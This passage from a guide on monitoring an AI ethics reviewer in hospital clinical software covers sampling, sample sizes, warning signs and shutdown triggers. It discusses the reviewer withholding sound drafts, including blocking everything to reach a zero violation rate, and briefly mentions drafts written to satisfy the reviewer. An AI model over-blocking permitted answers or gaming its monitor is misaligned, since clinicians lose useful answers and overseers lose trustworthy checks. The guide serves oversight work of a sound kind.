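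A staged release can also provide a fair comparison. For ClinGuard, Wu and colleagues plan a trial in which hospital units switch from usual care to the new system at randomly chosen times. Each unit starts in shadow mode and then requires human approval for every action that leaves the hospital. Units that have not yet switched serve as the comparison group. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the stopping criteria before a limited release begins, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result.

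### Step 4: Sample withheld, revised and allowed answers separately

After release, each group of answers hides a different error:

| Group | Error to look for | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Sound drafts that the system blocked | The draft and the record |
| Revised | Cosmetic fixes, lost facts and changed recommendations | The first draft, the final version and the record |
| Allowed | Faults that the reviewer missed | The answer and the record |

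A single random sample of all drafts would contain too few that the system revised or withheld. Suppose that of 1,000 drafts a day, the system allows 933, revises 62 and withholds 5. A random sample of 100 would include at least one withheld draft about 41% of the time.

To estimate how many faults reach clinicians, the hospital has to weight each group's fault rate by the group's size. If readers find faults in 0.2% of allowed answers and 5% of revised ones, clinicians see about 5 faulty answers a day, 1.9 from the allowed group and 3.1 from the revised group. More than half of the faulty answers therefore come from the revised group, although it makes up only about 6% of all answers.

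### Why a low violation rate can mislead

A system that withholds everything has a violation rate of zero. The choice of denominator can also make a useless reviewer look effective. In this table, 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty:

| System | Answers shown | Faulty answers shown | Faults per 1,000 questions | Faults as a share of answers shown | Sound drafts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
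| Withholds half at random | 500 | 10 | 10 | 2% | 490 |
| Withholds what the hypothetical reviewer flags | 933 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 49 |
| Withholds everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 980 |

Random blocking halves the number of faults per question without any ability to recognise one. A violation rate therefore needs several other figures beside it: the share of questions answered, the share of blocks that were false, the delay, and the number of answers that people checked. Independent readers should decide what counts as a violation, because in the Duke system the same rules both blocked answers and defined violations. A fair summary of the hypothetical system might read:

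> Clinicians received an answer to 93% of questions. Independent readers found faults in 2 of 1,000 answers shown (0.2%, plausible range 0.02% to 0.7%) and judged 73% of withheld drafts to be sound. Results for patients who need an interpreter appear separately.

### How many answers to check

Suppose readers check 200 randomly chosen answers and find no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>. By convention, a rate remains plausible until that chance falls below 5%:

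> (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.5%

Using a stricter threshold of 2.5% instead of 5% raises the upper bound on the fault rate to 1.8%. At 1,000 drafts a day, 200 clean answers are compatible with as many as 15 to 18 faulty drafts a day, depending on the threshold, compared with 20 a day for the hypothetical system without a reviewer.

To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital needs

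> *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

answers without a single fault. If it wants to allow for one fault, it needs about 4,700, and for two, about 6,300. It has to choose the number in advance, because extending the sample only after a bad result makes a false pass more likely. If readers themselves overlook one fault in ten, 2,995 becomes about 3,330.

At ten minutes each, checking 2,995 answers takes one person about 500 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work. Even a system with a true fault rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would probably fail the test, because the chance of finding no faults in 2,995 answers is only 22%. The result also applies only to the version the hospital tested, and only to patients as a whole. Making the same claim about patients who need an interpreter would require another 2,995 answers from that group.

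Amoei and colleagues also note that if serious harm occurs in 1% of cases, experts have to assess about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples. When the plausible range includes the hospital's limit, they advise checking more cases or restricting where clinicians use the tool. They also recommend a separate, tighter limit for serious harm. Most hospitals can realistically claim a rate under 0.1% only for faults that software can check automatically, such as a mismatched patient number.

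### Why patient outcomes are harder still to measure

Few faulty drafts lead to measurable harm, and most bad outcomes have other causes. Suppose 5% of patients have a serious complication unrelated to the software, and one faulty draft in 20 causes an additional one. If 2% of drafts are faulty, the total complication rate is 5.10%. A reviewer that stops nine out of ten faulty drafts lowers it to 5.01%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 930,000 patients in each group, while the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya had 9,691 in total.

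Some ethical harms never appear in the record. Susan, for example, had a mastectomy she would not have chosen if she had known about the alternative, which she learned of only from a friend. Outcome measures can also count respecting a patient's refusal as a failure.

In shadow mode, the reviewer cannot affect outcomes. *AI as an intervention* suggests that these silent trials measure something closer to the system's output, which correlates with the outcome of interest. After release, a hospital could count conversations about recorded wishes and ask patients whether they knew their options. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call for larger trials in ordinary practice that follow both physicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. Many hospitals will probably need to pool their data for trials of that size.

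### Signs that enforcement is failing

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides rise | The reviewer is wrong more often, or clinicians have stopped reading | Whether the overridden findings were correct |
| Many override reasons are identical | The system asks for reasons too often, or a menu offers an easy choice | Whether the record supports the reasons |
| Clinicians move to unapproved tools | Too many blocks, slow answers or fear of the log | Whether clinicians ask fewer questions, and what they say in an anonymous survey |
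| Queues grow | More findings than staff can read, or an absent recipient | Daily arrivals and completed reviews |
| Blocks fall mainly on some patient groups | The reviewer misreads their notes, or their drafts have more real faults | False blocks in each group, and paired cases |
| Findings almost disappear | A broken connection, or drafts written to satisfy the reviewer | Planted cases |

The remedy for a high override rate depends on its cause. If clinicians mostly override mistaken findings, the reviewer needs correcting, and coaching the clinicians would make care worse. ClinGuard sets a ceiling on the override rate for each type of task. If the rate exceeds that ceiling, staff adjust the threshold in shadow mode, and the new threshold takes effect only after clinicians have reviewed it.

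A small daily shortfall in review capacity can build into a long backlog. If 31 findings a day need a human reader and staff can read 25, the queue reaches 180 in a month, and a new finding then waits about a week.

The move to unapproved tools is the hardest sign to see, because the hospital's log contains nothing about them. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* studied the use of such tools through written answers from 357 physicians, but it was not designed to measure how common that use is, and physicians interested in technology may have been more likely to reply. Hospitals that punish people for using these tools will find it harder to learn why their own system drove them away.

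If the system withholds 10% of drafts for one group and 5% for another, the first group's drafts may contain more faults. A higher share of false blocks for one group is much stronger evidence of a problem with the reviewer.

### When to test again

Any change that could alter a verdict, or what follows from it, requires a new test. The amount of testing can depend on the change:

| Change | Minimum test |
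|---|---|
| Wording of a rule or prompt | Planted cases, and both versions on the same stored drafts |
| Threshold | Stored drafts, and a new estimate of the staff time needed |
| Drafting model or reviewing model | Planted cases and stored drafts, then a new period in shadow mode |
| Record system, document collection or connecting software | Planted cases through the whole system |
| New clinic or patient group | Shadow mode in that setting |

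A change can alter individual verdicts without altering the total number of flags, so comparing totals before and after is not enough. If a new prompt still flags 67 of 1,000 stored drafts, but 15 of those flags are new and 15 old ones have disappeared, 30 verdicts have changed. ClinGuard therefore requires tests for both newly allowed and newly blocked cases. It also sets a new monitoring baseline whenever the model or policy changes, since the old normal range may no longer apply.

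Vendors may update a model without any action by the hospital. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University policy paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), advises hospitals to require vendors to point out version changes that could affect safety. Running a small set of planted cases every morning could catch some changes the vendor did not announce.

Recent evidence suggests that many hospitals are better prepared to test AI tools before release than after it. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, in which 92% of organisations evaluated outside AI tools before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health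 tools included a plan for monitoring after release.

For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts and found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. These are small samples, and none concerned ethics reviewers. But an ethics reviewer's failure could go unnoticed for just as long, because a missed finding leaves no obvious trace.

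### When to switch enforcement, or the whole system, off

The hospital should switch off a form of enforcement when it does more harm than good. It should switch off the whole system when the drafts themselves are dangerous, or when they are safe only with a reviewer that has stopped working. These triggers are examples:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A hard stop delays urgent care | Replace it with a warning the same day, and investigate |
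| The share of correct blocks falls below the agreed minimum | Show those drafts with a note, except where showing them would breach privacy |
| The reviewer misses a planted fault that it used to catch | Tell clinicians that the check is unreliable, and hold high-risk recommendations |
| Nobody is available to receive escalations | Stop the recommendations that depend on them |
| Another patient's data reaches a clinician, and the cause is unknown | Switch off the whole system |
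| Serious faults in the answers shown exceed the agreed limit | Switch off the whole system |

For the last trigger, the hospital needs a number of faults that would rarely occur by chance. Suppose the limit for serious faults is 0.1% and readers check 500 answers a month. If the true rate were at the limit, they would find three or more faults in only about 1.4% of months. Three faults in a month is therefore a reasonable trigger, although a single death or clear breach should start an investigation at once.

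Joyce and colleagues advise planning a substitute workflow before a tool goes offline. In the cancer clinic, a nurse could check each patient's recorded wishes before the treatment meeting. Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause a tool. At least one of them should be on duty at any hour, and the clinic should rehearse a shutdown.

Before restarting the reviewer, staff should find the cause of the fault, run the planted cases again and return the reviewer to shadow mode for a short period. If they cannot find the cause, a few days without a recurrence do not justify a restart. A fault that affects 1 draft in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next 1,000 drafts.
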